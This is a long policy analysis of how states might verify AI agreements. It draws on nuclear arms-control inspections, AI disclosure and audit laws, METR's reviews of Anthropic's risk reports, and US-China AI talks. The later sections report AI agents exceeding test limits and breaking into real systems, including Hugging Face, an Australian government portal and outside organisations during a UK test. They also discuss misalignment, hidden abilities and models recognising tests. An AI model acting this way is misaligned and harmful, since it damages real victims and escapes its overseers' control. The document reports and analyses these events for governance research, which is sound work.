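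The analysis came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026 and covers a small number of mechanisms. Its percentages are consistent with counts of 3 out of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 out of 38 multilateral ones. If the researchers had counted five bilateral mechanisms instead of three, the ratio between the two percentages would fall from about ten to about six. Mechanisms from the same treaty are also not independent. The general pattern is still plausible, because mutual inspections are much easier to arrange between two countries than among a hundred.

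Andersson Sundén and colleagues also say that states have historically not asked for a challenge inspection, in which one country demands a check on another it suspects, when a great power backs the suspect. They give no figures for this. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an AI inspection automatically, so that no country has to make an accusation. This would help a small country that was afraid to accuse B. But A and B would have to agree in advance on what counts as unusual, and B might refuse automatic inspections just as Russia refused scheduled ones.

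### Whether inspections created trust

People who took part in the inspections often said that the inspections built trust. When the Americans opened their compound at Votkinsk in 1989, the US ambassador, Jack Matlock, told the guests that "conscientious fulfillment of one treaty breeds trust". In 2012, the American agency responsible for inspections credited "growing trust" with keeping the United States and Russia working together through various political climates. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* describes lasting friendships between officers, and at least half a dozen marriages that began at Votkinsk. The two countries also cooperated on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons under an American programme that began in 1992.

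Most of this evidence comes from people with an interest in the programme's success, and it concerns individuals more than governments. George Connell, one of the first American commanders at Votkinsk, had the "greatest respect" for the Soviet officers he worked with, but in 2012 he was not optimistic about working with the Russian government. A month earlier, Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Rogozin, had dismissed American assurances about missile defence by saying "Gorbachev believed, but we don't". If Coats's account is right, Russia was by then already testing the banned missile.

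It is also hard to tell from a government's behaviour whether it trusts its rival. The Americans stopped watching the gates at Votkinsk when an earlier treaty expired in 2009, and New START did not restore the monitoring. Wasil and colleagues suggest that greater trust between the two countries may have been part of the reason. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, cites a report that the monitoring was expensive and not very useful. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* says the Americans tried to restore it and Russia refused, which would suggest that the Americans still wanted to watch.

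There is better evidence that improved relations made inspections possible than that inspections built trust. In the early 1970s, the Soviets rejected inspections under the first agreements limiting long-range missiles because they feared espionage. They accepted far more intrusive inspections after Gorbachev came to power. Russia stopped New START inspections during the war in Ukraine, even though they had worked well for years. China suspended nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan. But relations don't explain everything, because inspections continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, when relations were already poor.

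Inspections may also have let the two countries cooperate without much trust, which is reliance by the definitions used here. *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* says the INF Treaty was based on "Trust but Verify", but the inspectors' job was mostly to verify. Connell told a reporter in the first year that he was "paid to be skeptical" and that everything was suspect until the Soviets proved otherwise. The right to open any canister made sense only if the Soviets might cheat.

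A trustworthy state would comply without inspectors, so removing them should help to distinguish trustworthiness from compliance that depends on inspection. The results are mixed. Russia began developing a banned missile, the 9M729, within a few years of INF inspections ending in 2001, but this doesn't prove that inspectors had been preventing it. A different organisation, the Novator design bureau, developed the missile, so inspectors at Votkinsk would probably not have seen it. After New START inspections stopped, Russia roughly kept to the limits. It may have had no wish to exceed them, or it may have expected American satellites to notice and the United States to respond. Russia's foreign minister said in 2026 that Russia would respect the limits only as long as the United States did. This arrangement requires each side to be able to detect a large breach, but not to trust the other.

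Better relations seem to have let inspectors in, and inspections then gave both sides better grounds for relying on each other. The first inspections may also have made later ones easier to accept. The two countries allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they allowed them for long-range ones, which mattered more to their security. Each side could learn from the first treaty that admitting inspectors did not cause a disaster, whatever it thought of the other's intentions. But this evidence comes largely from one pair of countries, and nobody can say how their relations would have developed without inspections.

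### How far the comparison with AI holds

Baker is cautiously optimistic that states could verify limits on training AI models with large numbers of specialised chips. If researchers first develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, the obstacles look like ones that nuclear inspectors have already dealt with. Nearly every country has agreed to disclose the locations of its nuclear energy facilities, and the two superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Host countries protected their secrets by examining inspectors' equipment, escorting inspectors and covering warheads. The cost was modest by military standards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had a verification budget of about $150 million in 2022.

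Baker finds that the strongest widely used verification system for each kind of nuclear agreement has had no known major failure. However, few states are known to have attempted a serious violation under those systems, so this record is limited evidence of how well they work. Weaker systems did fail. The IAEA's original inspections focused on sites that countries had declared, and missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. After Iraq came close to building a bomb, the agency gained the power to visit other sites in countries that agreed to this. It still depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look.

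A and B would face the same problem with undeclared data centres. Baker recommends starting with a limited system that states could strengthen quickly once they had the political will, because every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. The political will to strengthen nuclear inspections came partly from Iraq's near success in building a bomb. If inspections failed in a similar way with AI, B might gain an advantage that A could not undo.

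Andersson Sundén and colleagues see dual use as a bigger problem for AI than for chemical weapons. Finding the nerve agent sarin is incriminating because it has no civilian use, whereas finding AI chips doesn't reveal their purpose. Nuclear material is a closer comparison because it can fuel a power station or a bomb, but inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that inspectors could also distinguish an SS-20 missile from an SS-25 by the neutrons their warheads gave off. No instrument can measure the danger of an AI model with comparable certainty. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity much as they counted missiles, so arms control is a better model for limits on computing power than for limits on what AI models can do.

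Governments have made private companies accept foreign inspectors before. The Utah plant belonged to a private company, Hercules, and international inspectors regularly visit commercial chemical plants. Fujimoto and Benz note that companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. This difference is smaller than it seems, although AI companies may have more influence over the terms of inspection.

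A more serious difference is how fast the technology changes. The chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months. At that pace, AI capabilities would change at least eight times in the 16 years that the nuclear test treaty of 1974 took to enter into force. An AI agreement would probably need to let technical experts update its inspection methods without a new treaty each time.

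The inspectors would also be hard to recruit. International nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Former inspectors could also earn far more by joining the companies they had inspected, which might make some reluctant to offend a future employer. The chemical weapons inspectorate already loses expertise because it limits staff to seven years.

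The comparison is weakest when it comes to copying. An SS-20 that the Soviets destroyed in front of American inspectors was gone, but A could not be sure that B had deleted every copy of a model. Monitoring the exits of a data centre would not help much either. The inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore anything too small to hold a missile, but B could carry a model out on a drive that fits in a pocket, or send it over a network.

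## AI disclosure and audit rules in force: what they have revealed

The inspectors at Votkinsk worked for the rival government and reported to it, but existing AI disclosure rules mostly have companies report to regulators, customers or the public. A rival state therefore learns only what becomes public. Several of these rules have been in force long enough to show what companies disclose, whether anyone checks it and who uses it.

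### The Hiroshima reports

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) in 2023 and adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025, organisations have been able to report on how they follow the code. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich countries, publishes the reports. The first version had 39 questions on subjects such as risk testing, security and incident management. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) studied the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed staff of AI companies and civil society groups.

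Nine of the 24 organisations were Japanese, seven were American and none was Chinese. An organisation can take part only if its home country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or has adopted the OECD's AI principles, and China meets none of these conditions. Chinese officials can read what American companies publish under the scheme, while American officials get no information from it about Chinese companies.

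The reports, which range from 9 to 60 pages, are hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, one focused on particular models, and ten mixed the two. Many questions were only about whether an organisation did something, so it could answer that it had a policy without describing what the policy required. Most organisations did not separate measures already in use from those they were planning or testing. They described red-team exercises but rarely gave error rates or test scores.

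Some leading developers gave less detail than smaller firms, although they had more staff to write the answers. They often linked to documents on their own websites, which they can change later. Bogen and colleagues describe most of the answers as "high-level and difficult to verify". They recommend that organisations state which parts of a report an outside auditor has checked, who the auditor was and what they found.

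Writing a report helped some participants find gaps in their procedures and settle who was responsible for what, and participants could also see how other companies manage risk. But a company can learn from a competitor's report without relying on it, because it can borrow a good idea for testing models whether or not the competitor ever carries it out.

The OECD released a revised version in May 2026 that combines tick-box answers with written descriptions. Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo (2026), in *Inside AI risk management*, count 31 reports between June and September, compared with 25 in all of 2025. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version, and they can still submit reports. The tick-box answers make it easier to count how many companies claim to follow a practice, but no easier to check whether they do. Political interest may be fading. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues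 (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, point out that the statements G7 leaders issued at their June 2026 summit did not mention the process.

### A treaty, a certificate and joint tests

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed it on the first day. The convention commits governments to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to report periodically to the other parties on what they have done, but it does not provide for inspections. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. Even if China joined, its rivals would therefore learn little from the convention about the Chinese systems they fear most.

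Outside auditors can certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. The company has to show that it has a system for managing AI, including assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews. Certifiers normally return every year and repeat the full audit every three years. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, and other large technology companies hold one too. The certificate covers how the company manages AI, so it doesn't show that any particular model is safe. Competitors can see that a company has passed, but they normally cannot read the auditor's report. The certificate may help a customer choose between suppliers, but it would not help one country find out whether a laboratory in a rival country was secretly training a model.

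Government institutes have gone further and tested models together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. In their third joint exercise, in July 2025, they tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber-attack skills, in several languages. The exercise was mainly meant to improve test methods, not to judge the models. This work is valuable because two governments can't agree on a pass mark if the same test gives different results in each country's laboratory. But the network's members are mostly allies, and China is not a member. In July 2026 a Chinese state research academy launched its own initiative to pool tests of AI models, according to Tanner and colleagues, so the two sides may end up with separate methods.

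### Duties in law

Most safety practices at AI companies are still voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These frameworks describe how a company will manage risks as its models improve. The EU and three American states have now made some safety practices compulsory.

| Law | In effect | What large developers must disclose | Outside check |
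|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; inspection powers since August 2026 | To the public, a summary of training data; to EU regulators, technical documents and, for the most powerful models, serious incidents | The European Commission can demand documents and test models |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | To the public, a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; to the state, critical safety incidents within 15 days | No audit required |
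| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | To the public, a safety framework; to the state, critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No annual audit required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to California and New York | Annual independent audit from 2028 |

California's law lets a regulator learn about AI risks without revealing them to rivals. Developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using models internally, which outsiders could hardly learn about any other way. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers can also remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, if they explain the kind of material removed and keep the full version for five years. If B had such a law, A would know that B's officials were receiving reports but would have to take B's word for what the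 reports contained.

In California, a developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, which gives it a reason to promise less. Anthropic wrote a "frontier compliance framework" to supplement its voluntary safety policy. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), complains that the framework is weaker than the voluntary policy and contains nothing binding about models used internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility. Both could be right. A promise is better evidence if a court can enforce it, but lawyers will tend to limit such promises.

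The New York and Illinois laws have not yet produced any disclosures. The Paypers (2026) reports in *New York RAISE Act* that New York has opened registration for developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The first audits will show whether auditors get the access they need. An auditor chosen by the company might meet Illinois's requirements but still be unacceptable to a foreign rival.

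The EU's rules matter more to relations between countries, because they cover any company that offers a model in the EU, including American and Chinese ones. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, TNW reports. The EU, which has no frontier developer to match America's, can therefore demand evidence from American companies. But it must keep their secrets, so its findings won't automatically reach anyone else. The EU has delayed another part of the AI Act, giving companies 16 more months to meet the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, according to Tanner and colleagues.

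The US federal government relies on voluntary access to AI models. A June 2026 executive order set up a framework under which developers can give the government up to 30 days of access to a new model before its release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not directly mention testing, and that it is unclear how the framework will fit with the testing agreements a government centre already has with five companies.

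### An audit law that few employers visibly followed

The best evidence on how companies respond to a compulsory AI audit comes from New York City. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a law on software that scores or ranks job applicants. Employers that use such software to substantially assist or replace human judgement must hire an independent auditor to check it for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that the software is being used.

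The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40% of men and 28% of women, the impact ratio for women is 28 ÷ 40, or 0.7. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. The city's law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a bad result and still comply.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for these disclosures on the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit summaries from 18 employers, or fewer than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software falls under it. An employer with no published audit may not use such software, may have decided that a human makes the real decision, or may be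 ignoring the law.

Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, but this may be because employers with fair software were the most willing to publish. Suppose 100 of 200 employers have biased software, and that 15% of those with fair software publish an audit but only 1% of those with biased software do. The public would see 15 good results and one bad one, with nothing from the other 99 employers with biased software, and might conclude that hiring software was rarely biased.

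New York City did little to find violations. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller examined 32 companies that city officials had already reviewed. The officials had found one case of non-compliance, and the auditors found at least 17 possible ones. The officials relied mainly on complaints and received only two in about two years. Applicants seldom know that software rejected them, so they have little reason to complain.

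An AI agreement between states could fail in the same way if it let each state decide which of its projects counted. A state might say that a model was a research prototype, or that internal use was not deployment, and its rival could not tell what a gap in the records meant. The remedy is to define the covered projects by something inspectors can measure, such as the number of chips, and to require states with nothing to declare to report "none" explicitly. Inspectors might expose a false "none" as a lie, but a state can always give an innocent explanation for having reported nothing.

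### An outside review of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports and lets METR, the non-profit evaluator, review parts of them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues at length that misaligned models, those with aims their developer did not intend, are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its main claims include that the models probably aren't hiding strong abilities, that known misalignment will do little harm, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Anthropic also lists reasons it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes.

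Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's response on 20 October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

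A reviewer can agree that a model is low-risk and still reject the company's argument for it. Suppose a reviewer thinks, from general knowledge of what current models can do, that there is a 5% chance of serious danger. The company's tests come back clean, but they would have come back clean 90% of the time if the danger were real, and every time if it were not. The reviewer's estimate falls only to 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.95), or about 4.5%, so the tests have contributed almost nothing to the judgement that the risk is low. If the next model is much more capable, general knowledge of current models will give less reason for confidence, and tests of the same kind will not make up for that.

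METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had reached a similar verdict on an earlier report, from February 2026. Anthropic argued in that report that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion.

The October review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments. The publication of such criticism is some evidence that the review was honest, though it would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had had no right to block it.

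METR had much more access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but the public could check less of the result. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it had secured the right to report that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

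Anthropic resolved this trade-off between transparency and security by excluding its competitors. Everyone else has to rely on METR's judgement, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Even so, the access showed that Anthropic's public statement, though not false, sounded more certain than the company was. In public, Anthropic called the speed-up significant but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

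In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A rival government would probably care most about this second finding, which an outsider would miss if they knew only that METR had agreed with Anthropic about the risk.

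Some critics think METR is too close to Anthropic to be a real check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges believes that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many METR employees. METR's published criticisms suggest that these ties have not silenced it. They don't answer the complaint about authority, because METR could call the evidence inadequate but could not make Anthropic produce more.

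Gyges was responding to Amodei's September 2026 proposal that every frontier company give embedded outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Amodei said Anthropic would do so without waiting for the others, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors, however, work for a government that can punish the bank.

### The cost of admitting incidents

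In the summer of 2026, AI developers had to decide how much to say about models that had broken into real computer systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company disclosed three such incidents on 30 July. An outside firm had built the tests, and a mistake in its set-up had given the models internet access. The models had been told they were in a simulation.

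Anthropic had found these incidents by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million for an AI model to review, and the company found no other incident as serious. Preparing for METR's review had led Anthropic to look again, which a company that never expected an outsider to see its files might not have done.

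In a separate case, the British government's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its own account on 4 August. This is among the clearest examples of a government learning something important and unwelcome about another country's AI by testing it directly. The test depended on friendly relations and on the company's willingness to switch off safeguards for foreign officials.

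In July an agent OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 18 August OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, CNN and The Indian Express reported. The early disclosures may have made it easier for others to admit similar problems, or harder for them to stay silent, but each company might have been found out anyway.

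Anthropic disclosed the incidents, but its explanation of them changed. In a letter to Congress, it described them as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from the letter, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better, according to Mowshowitz. By 31 August Anthropic was attributing the incidents partly to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to cause harm while pursuing a narrow task. A government that read only the letter would have known about the break-ins but been misled about their cause. A rival would have more reason than Congress to suspect that the error was deliberate.

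TNW reported that by mid-October the European Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contained and tested their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, in an account carried by Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. It is unclear how far the AI Act applies, because some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers tests of this kind.

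According to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, a general drawback of disclosure is that a company that documents a risk but doesn't address it gives regulators and plaintiffs something to use against it, and may suffer more than one that never acknowledged the risk. The possible penalties also differ greatly between the EU and California. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face an EU fine of up to €600 million for a breach that its own disclosure had revealed. In California, it would risk at most $1 million per violation for failing to report an incident. It might not have to report a break-in there, since the state's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers cases involving death, injury or a catastrophic risk.

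That comparison overstates the case for silence. The Commission can fine a company for giving it false or incomplete information, so a company that conceals a break-in risks a fine once the Commission asks about it. The victims may also notice the break-in and make it public. The investigations would concern the break-ins, not the decision to disclose them, so a careful company would have had less to fear from disclosure. Still, a company that expects its rivals to stay silent has a reason to do the same.

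Candour can also earn some credit. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* includes the reaction of a reader who thought better of Anthropic for admitting so much, provided that it had left out nothing worse. Anthropic had disclosed, among other things, that agents had run without monitoring or restrictions while they had access to sensitive resources. Likewise, B's confession to a minor breach would reassure A only if A had some way of knowing that B was not hiding a major one.

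### What reaches a rival

The only measure that treats American and Chinese developers alike is an academic one, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Part of the fall from 2024 reflects harder questions and a different set of companies, but among those scored in both years, Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18.

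IBM scored 95, and two smaller companies that sell mainly to businesses scored 72 and 66. The other ten averaged about 30. They included Anthropic (46), Google (41), OpenAI (35), and the Chinese companies DeepSeek (32) and Alibaba (26). Leading American and Chinese developers were therefore similarly secretive, even though DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download the weights of many of their models. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the compute they used and what happened after release. A state checking a limit on training would most need to know about compute. It could not assume that a published figure was true, because the index records whether a company answers a question, not whether the answer is correct.

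Customers have more use for these schemes, though even they may struggle to judge what they read. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture capital investors. In it, 73% thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

Disclosure and audit rules have mainly benefited regulators, who can see confidential reports, ask follow-up questions and punish false answers. Rival companies have mostly learned from one another's published practices. They came closer to having a common inspector in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot review of the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might escape control. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, no company redacted anything important to the conclusions,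 except where the report said so. A shared reviewer can at least apply the same standard to each company. But all four companies are American, they took part voluntarily, and none is known to have slowed down or taken a greater risk because of what METR found at another.

No rival government is known to have relied on any of these schemes. This is partly because of how they are designed. China is outside the Hiroshima reports and the joint tests, California keeps its incident reports confidential, and Anthropic redacted its most informative evidence so that other developers would not see it. A Chinese official who reads about break-ins by American models might conclude that American companies are unusually honest, unusually careless or further ahead than expected. Only the first would be a reason to trust the companies, and even that would be little evidence of what the American government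 does with AI.

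## What the United States, China and their militaries have disclosed to each other

Openness is harder for the United States and China than for a company publishing a report, because each government has to decide what to tell the rival it fears most. Since 2024 they have exchanged promises about AI and agreed on ways to talk about it. They have told each other very little about their AI systems, at least in public, and neither has agreed to let the other check anything.

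### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The subjects included the technology's risks and its global governance, according to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television report. In separate accounts afterwards, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

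In Lima that November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and agreed that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The nuclear promise is valuable because an automatic launch would leave no time to correct a false alarm, but it covers only the final decision. Either country could keep this promise while an AI system detected incoming missiles, counted them and advised a president who had ten minutes to respond. Neither country offered evidence that it was complying. A country that inspected the other's launch system would probably learn something about how to disable it.

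The talks resumed after Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that during the visit the two delegations discussed a protocol for keeping criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. If American officials believe this, they may take any Chinese safety proposal as an attempt to slow the United States down, whatever its merits.

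Officials held the next round in September, as part of trade negotiations shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) carried the Chinese commerce ministry's announcement, which gave no details of what either side disclosed. At the White House on 24 September, Xi told Trump that the two countries should each use their strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other. He also spoke of building peace by accumulating mutual trust, according to the official Chinese account, Li and Yan's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026).

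### One agreement, two texts

Each government then published its own summary of what the presidents had agreed. The American wording below comes from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese wording comes mainly from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
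|---|---|---|
| Forum | A "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Subject | "Risks and benefits related to SI" | AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Warnings | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| Terminology | Both sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" | No such agreement |

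On 29 September, Trump signed an order making "super intelligence" the US government's official name for AI in general. Yangcheng Pai's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry, when asked about the new term, said it respected the American wording. This was a polite way of not adopting it. The difference in terms could matter if a government wanted to avoid reporting an accident, since it might argue that an ordinary model was not "super intelligence". The United States would find this argument awkward to use because its own order applies the name to AI in general.

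The two texts agree on the main points and are equally vague about them. Neither commits a government to reveal the weights, test results, training runs or military uses of any model. In the dialogue, each side can disclose as much or as little as it likes. The channel is for incidents, but neither text defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. Neither government gave the other a right to inspect a site, question staff or ask for the records behind a warning. If one country never sent a warning, the other could not show a breach of the agreement.

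The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing and handling crises between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Shenzhen News' *中美八项成果共识，全球瞩目* (2026) adds that they wanted to sign it soon.

### What November produced

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. China's summary of the September agreement mentions neither subject, so Bessent may have been describing only what the Americans wanted to discuss.

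Bessent also said that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as serious, or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is also unclear whether the channel exists. Kevin Rudd, head of the Asia Society, told Chinese television in early October that he understood it was already operating, but in November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to set up.

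There is no good evidence that the November round of the dialogue took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, and the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), mentions no round of AI talks. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met quietly, but the public learned nothing new about either country's AI from any such meeting.

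By the American account, Trump and Xi also agreed at their meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Bessent said this on 20 November, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement would go well beyond the nuclear promise of 2024, since it would also cover missile strikes and naval blockades. But Yang and Wang report only that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, with no mention of military decisions.

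The two accounts are compatible, because leaders often agree in private to things that one side prefers not to publish. But it would be hard to hold either country to the promise. Bessent did not define a "major" action or human involvement, which could mean anything from planning an attack to pressing a button when a machine recommends one. China could later say that it had promised something narrower, and there is no joint text to check that claim against.

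### What a warning would be worth

Suppose China finds an American AI agent inside a power company's network and thinks there is a 20% chance that the American government sent it deliberately. The United States then reports through the channel that the agent escaped from a company's test. If the United States reports 90% of accidents in time and falsely claims an accident in 30% of deliberate attacks, the report lowers China's estimate to 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.72), or about 8%. Without a report, the estimate would rise to about 64%.

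If the United States would report only 30% of genuine accidents in time, China would be as likely to receive a warning after an attack as after an accident. Its estimate would therefore stay at 20% whether or not it received one.

A low figure is plausible, because governments depend on companies to notice accidents. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent collecting Australian health data ran into a security barrier and broke into a government data portal. OpenAI noticed only in August and told Australia on 10 September, according to CCTV News. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. Australia, a close American ally, waited almost three months to be told. Washington could not have warned Beijing of such an incident before the company discovered it, even if it wanted to.

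The channel would work better if a warning included details the recipient could check. The United States could give the times of the intrusion, the network addresses the agent used and the files it opened, and Chinese engineers could compare these with their own logs. This would make a false story harder to maintain, although an attacker could still describe the intrusion accurately and lie only about its purpose. But the details might expose weaknesses in the company's security or show how the agent got in, so the American government would have a reason to leave some out.

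Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so they could still mistake a technical fault for an attack. EconoTimes reports this argument and LaRoche's comparison with the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. Those contacts let leaders explain themselves quickly but gave neither side a way to check whether an explanation was true.

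A channel also works only if both sides answer it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, according to the Pentagon. If either country treats contact as something it can withdraw when relations worsen, the channel may fail in the crises when it would be most useful.

### Scrutiny without permission

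Each country can also study the other's AI without asking. The clearest American example is from September 2025, when the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, evaluated three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and compared them with four American ones. The DeepSeek models' weights are public, so CAISI needed no help from the company or the Chinese government.

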